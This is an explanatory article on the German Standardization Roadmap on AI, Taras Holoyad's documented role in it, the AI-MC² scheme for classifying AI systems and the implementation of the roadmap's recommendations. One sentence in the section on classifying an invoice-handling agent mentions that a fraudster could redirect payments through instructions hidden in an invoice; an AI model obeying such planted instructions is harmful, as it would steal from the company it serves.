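# Taras Holoyad's contributions to the German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence

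## What is the roadmap, and what was Taras Holoyad's part in it?

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence (the Roadmap) is a national plan for technical standards on AI. DIN, Germany's national standards body, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical, electronic and information technologies, published a first edition in November 2020 and a second in December 2022, both on behalf of the federal economics ministry. In each edition they survey existing standards relevant to AI and point out gaps that new or revised standards should fill. The Roadmap is not a standard, and nobody has to comply with it.

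Hundreds of volunteers worked on the text, including Taras Holoyad, an electrical engineer at the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which regulates telecommunications, energy and other network industries in Germany. Holoyad is listed as an author of both editions and of a 2021 journal article about the first edition's scheme for classifying AI systems. It is much harder to establish what Holoyad wrote or argued within the project.

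### Standards and the bodies that make them

A standard is a document, agreed by consensus in a recognised body, that sets requirements or common terms for products, services or processes. Manufacturers, consumers, universities, testing institutes and public authorities can all send representatives to the standards committees. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses "standard" only for documents from the official national, European and international organisations. Other technical rules, such as guidelines and industry consortium documents, are called specifications and don't require consensus or the involvement of all stakeholders. Standards are voluntary unless a contract, law or regulation refers to them.

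Standards can help people assess the data that AI systems learn from. A program that recognises dog breeds, for example, learns from pictures that people have labelled by hand, and the labels may be unreliable. If several people label overlapping batches, the kappa statistic measures how far they agree. DIN and DKE cite it as a standard metric for comparing the reliability of labels, so a certifier could use it as one test of a system's training data.

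DIN has been Germany's standards organisation under a contract with the federal government since 1975, and it represents the country in the European body CEN and the international body ISO. DKE represents Germany in CENELEC and IEC, the corresponding bodies for electrical engineering. By 2020 almost 90 percent of the two organisations' standards work was European or international. A German roadmap is therefore largely a plan for what German experts should propose in those bodies.

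The central international committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Europe had only a temporary focus group when the first edition came out, but it now has a permanent committee, JTC 21, shared by CEN and CENELEC. The German committee, NA 043-01-42, works out the national position and follows the work of SC 42 and JTC 21. According to DIN (2023), it began in January 2018, became a joint DIN and DKE body in 2021 and had more than 100 experts by November 2022.

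European law gives some of these documents extra weight. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, lawmakers write only the essential requirements for a product into the law. The European Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications standards institute ETSI to work out the technical details, and lists the results as harmonised standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but a product that meets them has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it also meets the legal requirements. The EU's AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI, so the people who write the standards have a large influence on what the law requires in practice.

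### Why the government commissioned it

The German government called for the Roadmap in the national AI strategy it adopted on 15 November 2018. Under "Set standards", the tenth of the strategy's twelve fields of action, the government undertook to develop a roadmap for AI standards and specifications in a joint project with DIN.

The reasons were mostly economic. German institutes were strong in AI research, but the United States and China were far better at turning research into products that sold. DIN and DKE argued in the first edition that standards speed up this transfer and open foreign markets, especially for the small and medium-sized firms that make up over 99 percent of German companies. They put the benefit of standards to Germany at 17 billion euros a year. That estimate covers standards of every kind, so it doesn't measure the benefit of AI standards, and it comes from organisations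 whose business is standardization.

There was also a strategic argument that a country gains a head start when its own rules are adopted internationally, because its firms can build on solutions they already have. DIN and DKE warned that China and the United States understood this and might pursue ideas at odds with European values, for instance on discrimination or the control of data. Politicians would still decide what counts as ethical, and the standards would help engineers put those decisions into practice.

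The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, relied on harmonised standards to spell out the requirements for high-risk systems. The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore added the task of identifying standards that the Act would need.

### How the two editions were made

Work on the first edition began with a meeting on 16 October 2019 that drew more than 300 people from industry, science, politics and civil society. Seven working groups then developed the content on an online platform, and their heads reported to a steering group of twenty under Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The steering group met six times in 2020 and settled the final recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the working group heads. DIN and DKE say around 300 experts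 took part, but in their foreword they thank 273 people (185 authors and 88 other participants).

The second edition was a larger project than the first. More than 600 people attended its online opening on 20 January 2022, and more than 570 experts took part in nine working groups. In May 2021, a permanent Coordination Group of 17 members had replaced the steering group, with a mandate from the ministries for economic affairs, research and labour. It was responsible for the Roadmap's content and direction and for working to put its recommendations into practice. An Expert Group of 24 supported the Coordination Group.

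DIN and DKE added groups on sociotechnical systems (how people and organisations work with AI), financial services, and energy and the environment. They also moved ethics, which previously had its own group, into Basic topics. The heads of the groups were as follows.

| Topic | Heads, first edition | Heads, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Basic topics | Peter Deussen (Microsoft), Wolfgang Hildesheim (IBM) | Peter Deussen (Microsoft), Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (neurocat) |
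| Ethics | Tobias Krafft (Technical University Kaiserslautern) | No separate group |
| Quality, testing and certification | Maximilian Poretschkin (Fraunhofer IAIS), Daniel Loevenich (Federal Office for Information Security) | Poretschkin and Loevenich again |
| Security and safety | Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (secunet) | Rasmus Adler (Fraunhofer IESE), Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (neurocat) |
| Sociotechnical systems | No group | Rosmarie Steininger (Chemistree), Patricia Stock (REFA-Institut), Lajla Fetic (Bertelsmann Stiftung) |
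| Industrial automation | Christoph Legat (HEKUMA) | Legat again |
| Mobility | Reinhard Stolle and Bogdan Bereczki (Argo AI) | Simon Burton (Fraunhofer IKS), Christian Müller (DFKI) |
| Medicine | Johann Wilhelm Weidringer (German Medical Association) | Jackie Ma (Fraunhofer HHI), Dirk Schlesinger (TÜV AI Lab) |
| Financial services | No group | Oliver Maspfuhl (Deutsche Bank) |
| Energy and environment | No group | Mathias Uslar (OFFIS), Maximilian Schildt (RWTH Aachen University) |

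Holoyad did not head any of these groups or sit on the steering group or the Coordination Group. The classification of AI systems fell under Basic topics in both editions, so Deussen and Hildesheim were formally in charge of it in 2020, and Deussen and Seyerlein-Klug in 2022.

### Holoyad's post and affiliations

Holoyad is an electrical engineer who works on AI standardization at the Bundesnetzagentur in Mainz, according to the publisher's flyer for *Künstliche Intelligenz managen und verstehen* (2023). Holoyad edited the book, a practical guide to AI for managers, developers and regulators, with Schmid and Hildesheim. The flyer's one-sentence description is the fullest published account of Holoyad's job. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that it has taken part in national, European and international standards bodies from the beginning, so standardization was ordinary work for a member of its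 staff. Holoyad also gave talks on AI standards to an ETSI committee on testing methods.

The slides for one of those talks, *AI Standardisation* (Holoyad, 2023), presented at a meeting on 24 and 25 January 2023, give Holoyad's affiliation as "BMWK", the abbreviation for the economics ministry, but carry the Bundesnetzagentur's web address and an e-mail address at the agency. A month earlier, the second edition of the Roadmap had listed Holoyad's affiliation as "Bundesnetzagentur", and had used "BMWK" in the same list for two other people, Jens Brinckmann and Manfred Meiss. By September 2023, in *European standardisation synergy* (Holoyad, 2023), Holoyad's affiliation was again the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

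No known source explains the change. The agency falls within the ministry's area of responsibility, so Holoyad may have attended the January meeting on the ministry's behalf or spent a short time on loan to it, but both explanations are guesses. A change of employer is unlikely because the slides give the agency's addresses.

### The evidence for a personal contribution

The first edition lists Taras Holoyad of the Bundesnetzagentur as an author, along with two colleagues from the agency, Frank Raudszus and Jörg Schneider. The list is alphabetical and gives each person's name and employer, but not their working group or chapter.

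DIN and DKE listed the 185 authors separately from the 88 other participants, so being named an author meant more than having taken part. It did not necessarily mean drafting text, though. The authors include members of the steering group, among them Andreas Steier, then a member of the Bundestag, as well as Filiz Elmas of DIN, who coordinated the project. The list therefore shows that Holoyad was an author of the first edition, but not that he wrote any particular passage.

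In the second edition, DIN and DKE again list Holoyad among the authors, this time as the only one from the agency. Holoyad was also one of the 24 members of the Expert Group, the most specific role in the project recorded for Holoyad in any source. DIN and DKE appointed these members to support the Coordination Group, maintain contact with related initiatives, or both. The heads of the nine working groups reported regularly to these members.

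The two listings are separate pieces of evidence, because members of the Expert Group were not automatically authors. Sebastian Hallensleben of the technology association VDE was a member but is not on the author list. There is no record of what Holoyad did as a member.

The case that Holoyad contributed to the roadmap's classification scheme rests on a later article. In *The AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid*, published online on 2 August 2021, Schmid, Hildesheim, Holoyad and Kinga Schumacher of DFKI introduce as their own a three-dimensional scheme for describing AI applications. The roadmap's first edition had shown a scheme with the same three dimensions about nine months earlier.

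All four also appear in the first edition's author list, and Hildesheim jointly headed the group responsible for the subject. Holoyad probably contributed to the Roadmap's classification, having co-signed an article on the same scheme within the year, but this is an inference. A joint article does not show who had which idea or who drafted the corresponding pages of the Roadmap, and group members who did not sign the article may have done some of the work.

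One source, the flyer for the 2023 book, credits Thomas Schmid, a computer scientist at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg, with helping to shape the classification of AI systems in the Roadmap. It does not credit Holoyad with this, and it lists Hildesheim, but not Holoyad, as a delegate to JTC 21. These omissions are weak evidence, because the biographies are only a few lines each and were written to sell a book. Even so, while Holoyad can safely be said to have helped develop the scheme in the article, a role in developing it for the Roadmap is only probable.

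No author list, biography or slide shows that Holoyad belonged to the working group on quality and certification, led by Poretschkin and Loevenich, for either edition of the Roadmap. Holoyad was interested in the subject, and the January 2023 slides include a proposal for work on testing AI methods in communications, but that is not evidence of membership in 2020 or 2022. The Roadmap's proposals on certification should therefore not be attributed to Holoyad.

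## How does the classification of AI systems work?

The classification scheme describes an AI system by its methods (how it works), its capabilities (what it does) and its criticality (how much harm it could do). In the roadmap's first edition, DIN and DKE call an overview of methods and capabilities indispensable in a growing market because it helps people avoid mistakes when they develop, deploy and certify AI.

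Most elements of the classification already existed, and the new step was to combine them. The split between methods and capabilities comes from a position paper by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The entries for both draw on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The criticality levels come from the Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body to the German federal government.

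### Methods

Researchers often divide AI into symbolic and sub-symbolic methods. In a symbolic system, people write facts and rules, and the program applies them to individual cases. A sub-symbolic system derives general rules from many individual cases. For example, a symbolic program for granting loans might reject anyone whose debts exceed a fixed share of income. A sub-symbolic one would derive its criteria from records of past loans and whether borrowers repaid them.

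DIN and DKE sort AI methods into four families along a spectrum from symbolic to sub-symbolic. Knowledge representation and inference, at the symbolic end, includes ontologies (formal vocabularies for a subject), programs that prove logical statements, and Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities. Machine learning is at the sub-symbolic end, and its subdivisions depend on what the system learns from. In supervised learning, the system receives the right answer for every training example, in partially supervised learning for some of them, and in unsupervised learning for none. In reinforcement learning, it receives feedback only on whether it did well or badly.

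A broad family of methods for problem solving, search, optimization, planning and decision-making lies between these ends. It includes game-playing algorithms and evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by varying and selecting them. Hybrid learning combines symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques, for instance by extracting readable rules from a trained neural network.

Users can choose how much detail to give. They can describe a system as "machine learning", or narrow this to "supervised learning", then "neural networks", then "convolutional neural networks", a type of network suited to images.

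### Capabilities and the matrix

The capability groups rest on the assumption that AI imitates human abilities. Perception covers interpreting images, sounds, touch, smell and taste, as well as social signals such as gestures. Understanding covers evaluation, memory, prediction and decisions. Action is mostly robotics but also includes software agents, such as bots that carry out transactions. Communication covers language processing, from translation to spoken dialogue, and interaction between people and machines.

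DIN and DKE classify AI systems in a matrix with about 40 methods as rows and 24 capabilities as columns. A cell is filled if developers often use the method to achieve the capability, and empty if they rarely or never do. Readers can look down the column for image understanding to see how machines interpret images, or along the row for neural networks to see what people use them for. DIN and DKE suggest that the matrix could also support a labelling requirement, under which sellers would state the methods and capabilities in their products.

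The matrix records common practice, so a filled cell is not evidence that a method works well. Its key also does not define a threshold for "often".

### Criticality and autonomy

An assessor determines a system's criticality by considering how harm could occur and how far it could extend, for example to people's privacy or physical safety. The assessment covers the hardware, software and training data, the people who build, test and use the system, and every phase from development to use. DIN and DKE want developers, testers, users and lawmakers to be able to make this assessment. They describe five levels of criticality and the measures that should apply at each.

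| Level | Potential for harm | Examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or minimal | Purchase recommendations, detection of anomalies in factories | Ordinary quality checks |
| 2 | Some | Dynamic pricing that isn't personalised, automatic settlement of insurance claims | Risk impact assessment, disclosure, investigation of misconduct |
| 3 | Regular or considerable | Automatic lending decisions, fully automated logistics | Level 2 measures plus approval procedures |
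| 4 | Substantial | AI-based medical diagnosis, automated driving | Level 3 measures plus publication of algorithms and parameters, and an interface for direct intervention |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Autonomous weapons, systems that override the presumption of innocence | Partial or complete ban |

The Data Ethics Commission drew the levels as a pyramid with a wide base because it assumed that a large share of AI applications would need no special regulation. DIN and DKE would allow certification at levels 1 to 4 but forbid it at level 5, since a certificate can't ensure that such a system will do no serious harm. They also noted that the pyramid lacked a procedure for legal and ethical evaluation, and suggested adding dimensions to describe the extent of possible harm more concretely.

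Alongside the scheme, DIN and DKE describe three classes of autonomy, also taken from the Data Ethics Commission. An "algorithmically based" system supplies information for a human decision. An "algorithm-driven" system takes over part of the decision, or shapes it so that the person has less room to choose. An "algorithmically determined" system decides alone, without human review of the individual case. Autonomy is not a fourth dimension of the scheme, but it is relevant to criticality. Schmid and colleagues name the degree of human supervision as one factor that may influence a system's potential for harm.

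### Traffic signs in a truck and a self-driving car

DIN and DKE illustrate the scheme with software that recognises traffic signs in camera images. The method (machine learning) and the capability (perception) are the same in a conventional garbage truck and in a self-driving car. The truck has a human driver, who can ignore a wrong reading, so DIN and DKE rate its potential for harm as "no or minimal". The self-driving car has to act on what the software detects, and they rate its potential for harm as "substantial" (level 4).

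They also cite a test of driver-assistance systems already on the market, in which 12 cars drove a course with 40 speed-limit signs. The best system recognised 38 signs (95 percent) and the worst 13 (32.5 percent). The systems had particular trouble with signs that were taped over, displays in tunnels and on gantries, and limits that applied only to a turning lane. According to DIN and DKE, autonomous driving would need a recognition rate of 99.9 percent, so even the best system missed signs about 50 times as often as would be acceptable.

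DIN and DKE do not explain how they arrived at the 99.9 percent target. A system would have to read about 3,000 varied signs without a mistake before a tester could be 95 percent confident that it met the target. A course with 40 signs can expose a poor system, but it has too few signs to show that a system meets the target. For certification, DIN and DKE call for a standardized set of training data and benchmark tests.

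The truck's low rating is questionable. DIN and DKE themselves warn that recognition rates below 80 percent create considerable product-liability risks even when the software only assists a driver. A driver who trusts a wrong reading can still speed past a school, so "no or minimal" seems to understate the potential harm from a system that performs as poorly as the worst in the test.

### From the pocket book to the second edition

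For more detail, the first edition refers readers to a "recently published Beuth Pocket", almost certainly *Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, which Schmid and co-authors published in 2020 with Beuth, DIN's publishing house. Schmid's group had therefore published on the subject before the Roadmap appeared, which makes it more likely that the Roadmap's scheme came from them.

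In their 2021 article, Schmid and colleagues named the scheme the AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid, or AI-MC² Grid. They renamed perception "sense" and understanding "process and understand", and they based the capabilities more fully on educational research, mainly the taxonomy of learning goals that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom began in the 1950s. The revised taxonomy combines four kinds of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive) with six levels of thinking, which gives up to 24 human cognitive abilities. They argue that current AI systems have only some of these abilities.

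Schmid and colleagues also added a second worked example, the automatic settlement of insurance claims, to show how to classify a system with several parts. An insurer's software might recognise damage in a photograph, gather information from documents, evaluate the claim and pay the customer. For a dented fender, they put the first two steps at level 2 and the last two at level 3, because the last two settle the claim. A regulator could then set stricter audit requirements for the evaluation step alone.

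The example also shows how much the risk level depends on the assessor. The pyramid puts automatic claims settlement at level 2, but Schmid and colleagues put two of its steps at level 3 when they assess them separately. They add that the risk could reach level 5 for a nuclear power plant, which seems to confuse the damage in the claim with the damage the software could do. A wrong payout after a reactor accident would be expensive, but the claims software would not have caused the accident.

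These examples illustrate the scheme, but no test of it is known. A simple test would be to have several people classify the same systems independently, then measure their agreement with the kappa statistic. None of the 11 works listed as citing Schmid and colleagues has a title that suggests such a test, and their subjects range from polymer membranes to newsrooms.

DIN and DKE based the classification in the second edition on the 2021 article. The capabilities became "perceive", "process", "act" and "communicate", and the family for problem solving and planning became "classical artificial intelligence". They also added newer methods, including generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete so that one learns to produce realistic data. The diagram still has criticality as its third dimension, and readers can use the classification to describe a system. However, the section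 no longer includes the matrix showing which methods usually serve each capability, or the measures for each criticality level.

### Weaknesses of the scheme

In the first edition, DIN and DKE concede that their groups of capabilities are "not selective", meaning that they overlap. Optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, counts as communication in the first edition and as perception in the second. In the second edition, DIN and DKE also list the same seven examples under both "process" and "communicate", including language translation, semantic searching and user modelling. Two competent assessors could easily classify the same program differently, which is a serious problem if the classification is meant for comparing products.

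Heymann, Huang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they wanted to rank the risks of AI in electricity transmission. In *AI systems in the energy sector* (2026), they discuss a three-dimensional framework that is evidently the AI-MC² Grid. They call the choice of capabilities "highly arbitrary" because there is no widely accepted mapping between algorithms and what they can do. The matrix in the first edition was an attempt at such a mapping, but it was never widely accepted. The objection matters less for a traffic-sign reader, whose purpose is obvious, than for a model that can do many things. Heymann and colleagues still drew on the framework for their own method, in which assessors answer yes-or-no questions about risks and weight each question.

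The other two dimensions don't determine a system's criticality. An engineer can identify a system's methods from its design and its capabilities from what it does, but the truck and the car show that neither is enough to establish the potential for harm. In *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems*, a set of slides for JTC 21, Holoyad therefore describes the risk classes as "externally identified". Someone has to decide the level before using the scheme, and DIN and DKE recommended a standardized initial check for this.

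Holoyad also limits the approach to systems not created to harm humans, for example by monitoring, sorting or killing them. Read this way, the scheme excludes the autonomous weapons at level 5 of the pyramid.

Even a correct criticality level would not show whether a system deserves trust. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Criticality of AI Systems in their respective Application Contexts*, a white paper on the EU's similar risk levels, German experts call criticality a "necessary but not sufficient building block for trustworthiness". A medical system at level 4 can work very well or badly.

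The list of methods also goes out of date quickly. Neither edition's table includes the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, although researchers introduced it in 2017. Both tables have an entry for "transformation architectures", but this refers to other methods, such as techniques for extracting rules from neural networks. In *Towards a Technical Definition of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Software Systems*, Nolle (2025) argues that listing specific methods is an ineffective way to define AI because innovation is so rapid, and instead proposes a taxonomy of core abilities such as search, optimisation and learning.

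Nolle's argument is about defining AI, and it applies less strongly to a descriptive scheme. If a legal definition omits a method, a system that uses it could go unregulated, whereas a method missing from a descriptive table is easy to add. Schmid and colleagues present their tables as a non-exhaustive snapshot that would need additions, and a transformer fits under "neural networks" without any change to the four families.

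### Classifying a language-model agent

A present-day AI agent is harder to classify. Suppose a small company uses one to handle its invoices. A language model reads e-mails and scanned invoices, compares them with the company's orders, writes to suppliers about discrepancies and pays the invoices that are correct.

The agent's method is machine learning, specifically neural networks, but its training is harder to classify. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, so the right answers come from the documents themselves. Neither edition has an entry for this self-supervised learning. Both include reinforcement learning, which developers usually add afterwards.

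The agent has capabilities from all four groups, since it reads scans, checks figures, makes payments and writes e-mails. Its criticality might be level 2 or 3, by analogy with the insurance example. It is algorithmically determined if it pays without approval, but closer to algorithmically based if an employee decides on every payment.

From this description, a regulator can see that the agent acts as well as writes, and that the payment step deserves the most attention. But an agent that writes software or books business trips could have the same methods and the same four groups of capabilities. The scheme leaves out which accounts and tools an agent can use, how long it works unsupervised, and how often it makes mistakes. It also doesn't cover the danger that a fraudster could redirect payments with instructions hidden in an invoice. These details affect an agent's risk far more than its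 family of methods does.

Schmid and colleagues recommend dividing a complex system into components and classifying each one. That works for insurance software with separate programs for images and payments, but the invoice agent uses a single model for nearly everything. The company can also assign a new task by typing a sentence, which may raise the agent's criticality without any change to the software.

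It is also unclear whether to classify the agent or the model inside it. The invoice agent has a single criticality level, but a language model does not, because its developer may sell it for thousands of uses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a related difficulty in regulation. The EU's AI Act places different obligations on model providers and system providers, but definitions of a "model" are sparse and often depend on the definition of a system. Terms from classical agent architectures and early machine learning also fit large language models poorly.

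Schmid, Hildesheim and Holoyad are not known to have replied directly to these criticisms, but they have updated their work. Their 2023 German book already used a virtual assistant for customer service and language generation as examples, according to its flyer. An English version, *Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, followed in June 2026.

According to Lancaster University Leipzig's *LU lecturer Thomas Schmid publishes new book* (2026), the English book covers generative AI and transformers. Schmid, Hildesheim and Holoyad keep the three dimensions, now under the formula AI=MC², and propose an "AI Label", a transparency seal based on them. Covering transformers fills the most obvious gap in the earlier tables. However, the overlap between capabilities would matter more in practice with a seal, because two companies with similar products could receive different labels.

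## What did the two editions recommend, and what was carried out?

In the first edition of the Roadmap, DIN and DKE identified more than 70 needs, mostly for standards. They also made five overarching recommendations, larger projects for standards bodies, researchers and politicians to carry out together. In 2022, with the AI Act approaching, they made six new recommendations. By the end of 2024, many of the missing standards had appeared or were in progress, but the project with the highest priority, a way to test and certify AI systems, was still unfinished.

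Holoyad was not among the group members and working-group heads who adopted the recommendations by consensus, so no recommendation should be credited to Holoyad personally.

### The five recommendations of 2020

DIN and DKE gave the highest priority to "Trusted AI", a national programme for testing and certifying AI systems. Without reliable tests, buyers and authorities could not check a seller's claim that a system was robust or safe. The programme would try out test methods on real applications and standardize the methods that worked. Some tests would examine the product, and others the way a company develops and runs its AI. DIN and DKE hoped this would become the world's first certification programme for AI.

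The roadmap also recommended an "initial criticality check", a quick test of whether a system could endanger people's rights or democratic values. A program that detects worn bearings in a factory would pass and face no further ethical requirements, while one that sorts job applicants would need a closer look. The check was partly a response to the complaint that ethical requirements meant bureaucracy.

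A basic security standard would bring together the many existing rules on IT security, safety and privacy, and also cover risks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data. Individual industries could then build their own standards on it.

Data reference models are shared descriptions of data that let the AI systems of different companies work together. If a supplier and a manufacturer record part numbers differently, for example, their systems can't process orders without human help. DIN and DKE thought this was especially important in Germany, where many small and medium-sized firms have to cooperate to make a product.

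The last recommendation was to analyse use cases, meaning typical applications of AI in industry. AI methods change quickly and vary by application, so DIN and DKE wanted standards writers to test their drafts on real applications and revise them as they learned more.

### The six Basic topics needs

The classification scheme was part of the analysis in the Basic topics chapter but was not one of its six numbered needs. Within those needs, DIN and DKE mention the scheme only once, describing it as already outlined when they call for a technology roadmap. The table shows the six needs and their status as of October 2022, according to the second edition.

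| Need | What DIN and DKE wanted | Result by October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system standard | German participation in an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI | Assigned to an existing project, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Technology roadmap | A summary of AI trends, with advice for German industry | Not among the needs assigned to standards projects |
| Risk management | Guidance on AI risks, plus guidelines for assessing a system's impact | Assigned to an existing project, ISO/IEC 23894 |
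| Data quality management | German contributions to planned projects on data for machine learning | Assigned to an existing project, the ISO/IEC 5259 series |
| Transparency and discrimination | Standards for explainable AI and measures against discrimination | New projects, ISO/IEC TS 12791 and ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Design principles | A single life-cycle model in place of separate German and international ones | New projects, ISO/IEC TS 5471 and ISO/IEC 5338 |

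Four of the six needs concerned work that SC 42 had already begun or was about to begin. For these, DIN and DKE mainly asked German experts to take part. For the management-system standard, they also asked for money to make this possible.

### Testing and certification

Conformity assessment means showing, by testing, inspection or certification, that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In the 2020 chapter on conformity assessment, DIN and DKE called for agreed test criteria, reproducible test methods and a certification system that used Germany's existing laboratories. They wanted to check technical properties first, and legal and ethical requirements separately. For example, a laboratory could measure how often a lending program makes mistakes without deciding whether a bank should be allowed to use it.

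Even the technical tests needed more research. Testers of conventional software can measure how much of a program their tests cover, and researchers had proposed similar measures for AI. However, DIN and DKE cite a meta-study that found only a low correlation between these measures and a system's robustness against attacks, so high coverage did not necessarily mean that a system was hard to fool. Mathematical proofs that a neural network behaves correctly were an alternative but needed enormous computing power for networks as large as those in self-driving cars.

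In the 2022 edition, DIN and DKE called for a "horizontal" quality standard, one that applies to AI in every industry. More specific tests and certificates could then build on it, according to DIN's *Recommendations for Action for AI Standardization*, a summary of that edition. DIN and DKE also called for research on how to measure a neural network's uncertainty, how to certify the test tools themselves, and how to combine the results of separate tests.

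Some of the organisations behind these proposals had an interest in them. "Trusted AI" was to build on a joint programme of Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security, which employed the testing group's two heads. The TÜV Association, whose members sell testing and certification, took part in the steering group and later in the Coordination Group. These organisations also had much of the relevant expertise, and the other members agreed to the recommendation. Even so, a group with different members might not have put certification first.

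### Six new recommendations as the AI Act approached

Certification was again the first recommendation in 2022. DIN and DKE recommended a conformity assessment and certification programme for all kinds of AI systems, and now justified it mainly with the draft AI Act. The rest of their argument had hardly changed since 2020. Without good tests, they argued, nobody could back up a claim that a system was trustworthy.

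Two other recommendations closely followed the draft Act. One was to build data infrastructures and write standards for data quality. Developers need large datasets to train and test their systems, and the draft required data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. The other was to consider humans as part of the system throughout its life. The draft required human oversight, including a "stop button", but someone still had to work out what a person needs to know to decide when to press it.

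The remaining three recommendations were for particular sectors:

- **Medicine:** Hospitals could improve a cancer-detection program by feeding it corrected images, but each update might require a new assessment of the whole device. DIN and DKE wanted a faster procedure for systems that keep learning.
- **Mobility:** They called for a catalogue of best practices and minimum safety requirements for AI in vehicles, with monitoring after the vehicles are in use.
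- **Energy and the environment:** They wanted common data standards and better models of change over time. For example, the standard method for calculating emissions from electricity used a fixed factor, although emissions vary with the wind and sun.

The overarching recommendations no longer included the initial criticality check, probably because the Act had its own risk classes. They also left out the basic security standard, which is harder to explain, since DIN and DKE reported in the same edition that there was still no concrete European or international project for one.

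The Basic topics chapter grew from six needs to 27, partly because it now included ethics. One new need was to find out how far existing standards covered the Act's requirements for language technologies.

DIN and DKE supported the Act's risk-based approach but thought the draft's broad definition of AI needed clarification. They also warned that makers of medical devices might have to satisfy two sets of rules and deal with two testing bodies.

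### Counting the needs

The first edition's total was given in 2020 as "over 70" needs, which DIN and DKE later counted as 78. The second edition has 116. DIN's progress brochures give higher totals, 83 and 122 "needs for action", because they include the overarching recommendations.

The figures below for the first edition come from DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (dated 5 February 2024). Those for the second come from its *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (dated 4 December 2024).

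| Addressed to | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | 46 | 88 |
| Researchers | 10 | 14 |
| Lawmakers | 11 | 9 |
| Nobody in particular (notes) | 11 | 5 |
| All of the above groups (overarching recommendations) | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **83** | **122** |

DIN and DKE call all 116 needs in the second edition "standardization needs", but DIN's breakdown assigns only 88 of them to standards bodies. That breakdown has varied somewhat, as DIN had assigned 85 needs to standards bodies and 18 to researchers in an April 2024 version of the second brochure.

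### What was carried out

The first edition listed 46 needs for standards bodies to address. By October 2022, DIN and DKE had matched 20 of them with existing projects or standards and started new projects for another 15. They could not place the remaining 11, either because the responsible committees lacked AI expertise or because the needs were still too vague.

The 20 matches are weak evidence of the Roadmap's influence, since the matched work might have gone ahead without it. For instance, DIN and DKE matched the need for a data reference model with an international standard on big data from 2020, the year the first edition came out.

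Progress appears to have been slow, as is usual in standardization. In its December 2024 brochure, DIN sorts the second edition's 88 needs for standards bodies into six groups, from "not yet dealt with" to "implemented". The largest group contains 35 percent of the needs, so at most 31 had been fully implemented two years after the edition came out.

The need for a management-system standard is the easiest to trace. When the first edition appeared, the members of SC 42 were still voting on whether to start the project. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023, and DIN published a German draft, *Informationstechnik* (2025), on 19 September 2025. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate based on it does not show that a particular product works well.

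The risk-management guidance also became a standard, ISO/IEC 23894, which came out in 2023 and became a European standard in 2024. DIN has offered a German version since July 2025. SC 42 began a separate project under German leadership in August 2022, ISO/IEC 42005, for the impact assessments that the first edition had also requested.

At the national level, the need for technical test criteria led to DIN/TS 92004, a scheme for assessing the risks of an AI system throughout its life. The scheme can help testers decide what to examine, but it does not replace the tests. The need for explainable AI led to DIN SPEC 92001-3. DIN SPEC 92005 covers ways to quantify uncertainty in machine learning, one of the research topics from the second edition.

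Progress on the five recommendations of 2020 was uneven:

- **Trusted AI:** A project called "Zertifizierte KI" (certified AI) began in early 2021 to develop test criteria, methods and tools.
- **Use cases:** SC 42 published a collection of use cases, ISO/IEC TR 24030, in May 2021. That was only six months after the first edition, so most of the work was probably already done.
- **Criticality check:** In its February 2024 brochure, DIN cites ISO/IEC 42005 as the response. But that document guides organisations through a full impact assessment, whereas the recommendation was for a quick check to spare harmless systems such work.
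- **Data reference models:** DIN and DKE pointed to international projects on data quality and the data life cycle. These are useful, but good data can still be in incompatible formats.
- **Basic security standard:** DIN names only a committee on IT security, and no standard.

DIN's December 2024 brochure lists work related to the certification programme recommended in 2022, namely a research project called AICRIS and ISO/IEC 42006, a draft international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. DIN had also begun a specification for AI test tools. These are parts of a certification system, but not yet the general programme that DIN and DKE wanted.

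The Coordination Group also selected "lighthouse projects" to gain practical experience and show where standards were missing. The first was safe.trAIn, which has worked since 2022 on ways to prove that AI is safe enough for driverless regional trains. DIN's December 2024 list of new projects includes three specifications on AI in railways. The group gave provisional status to three other projects, on medical diagnosis, cloud services and the non-destructive testing of materials, because their funding was not yet secure.

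In January 2022, a separate project began looking at whether existing standards were ready for AI. Germany has more than 30,000 standards, and many were written before anyone expected AI in the products they cover. The project team planned to define "AI readiness", review standards in selected fields and develop a prototype AI tool to help review the rest.

### Priorities and participation

In the first edition, the ethics group concentrated on AI that makes decisions and largely left out AI that generates text, images or sound, a choice that has aged badly. The group argued that the ethical problems of generative AI come mainly from how people use it and less from how it is developed. But developers also make ethical choices when they select training data or decide which requests a system should refuse.

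DIN and DKE partly corrected this in the second edition, which calls for standardization work on bias in training data and on connecting language models to structured knowledge. By December 2024, DIN had a user group on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products, and had started a specification on knowledge graphs for language models.

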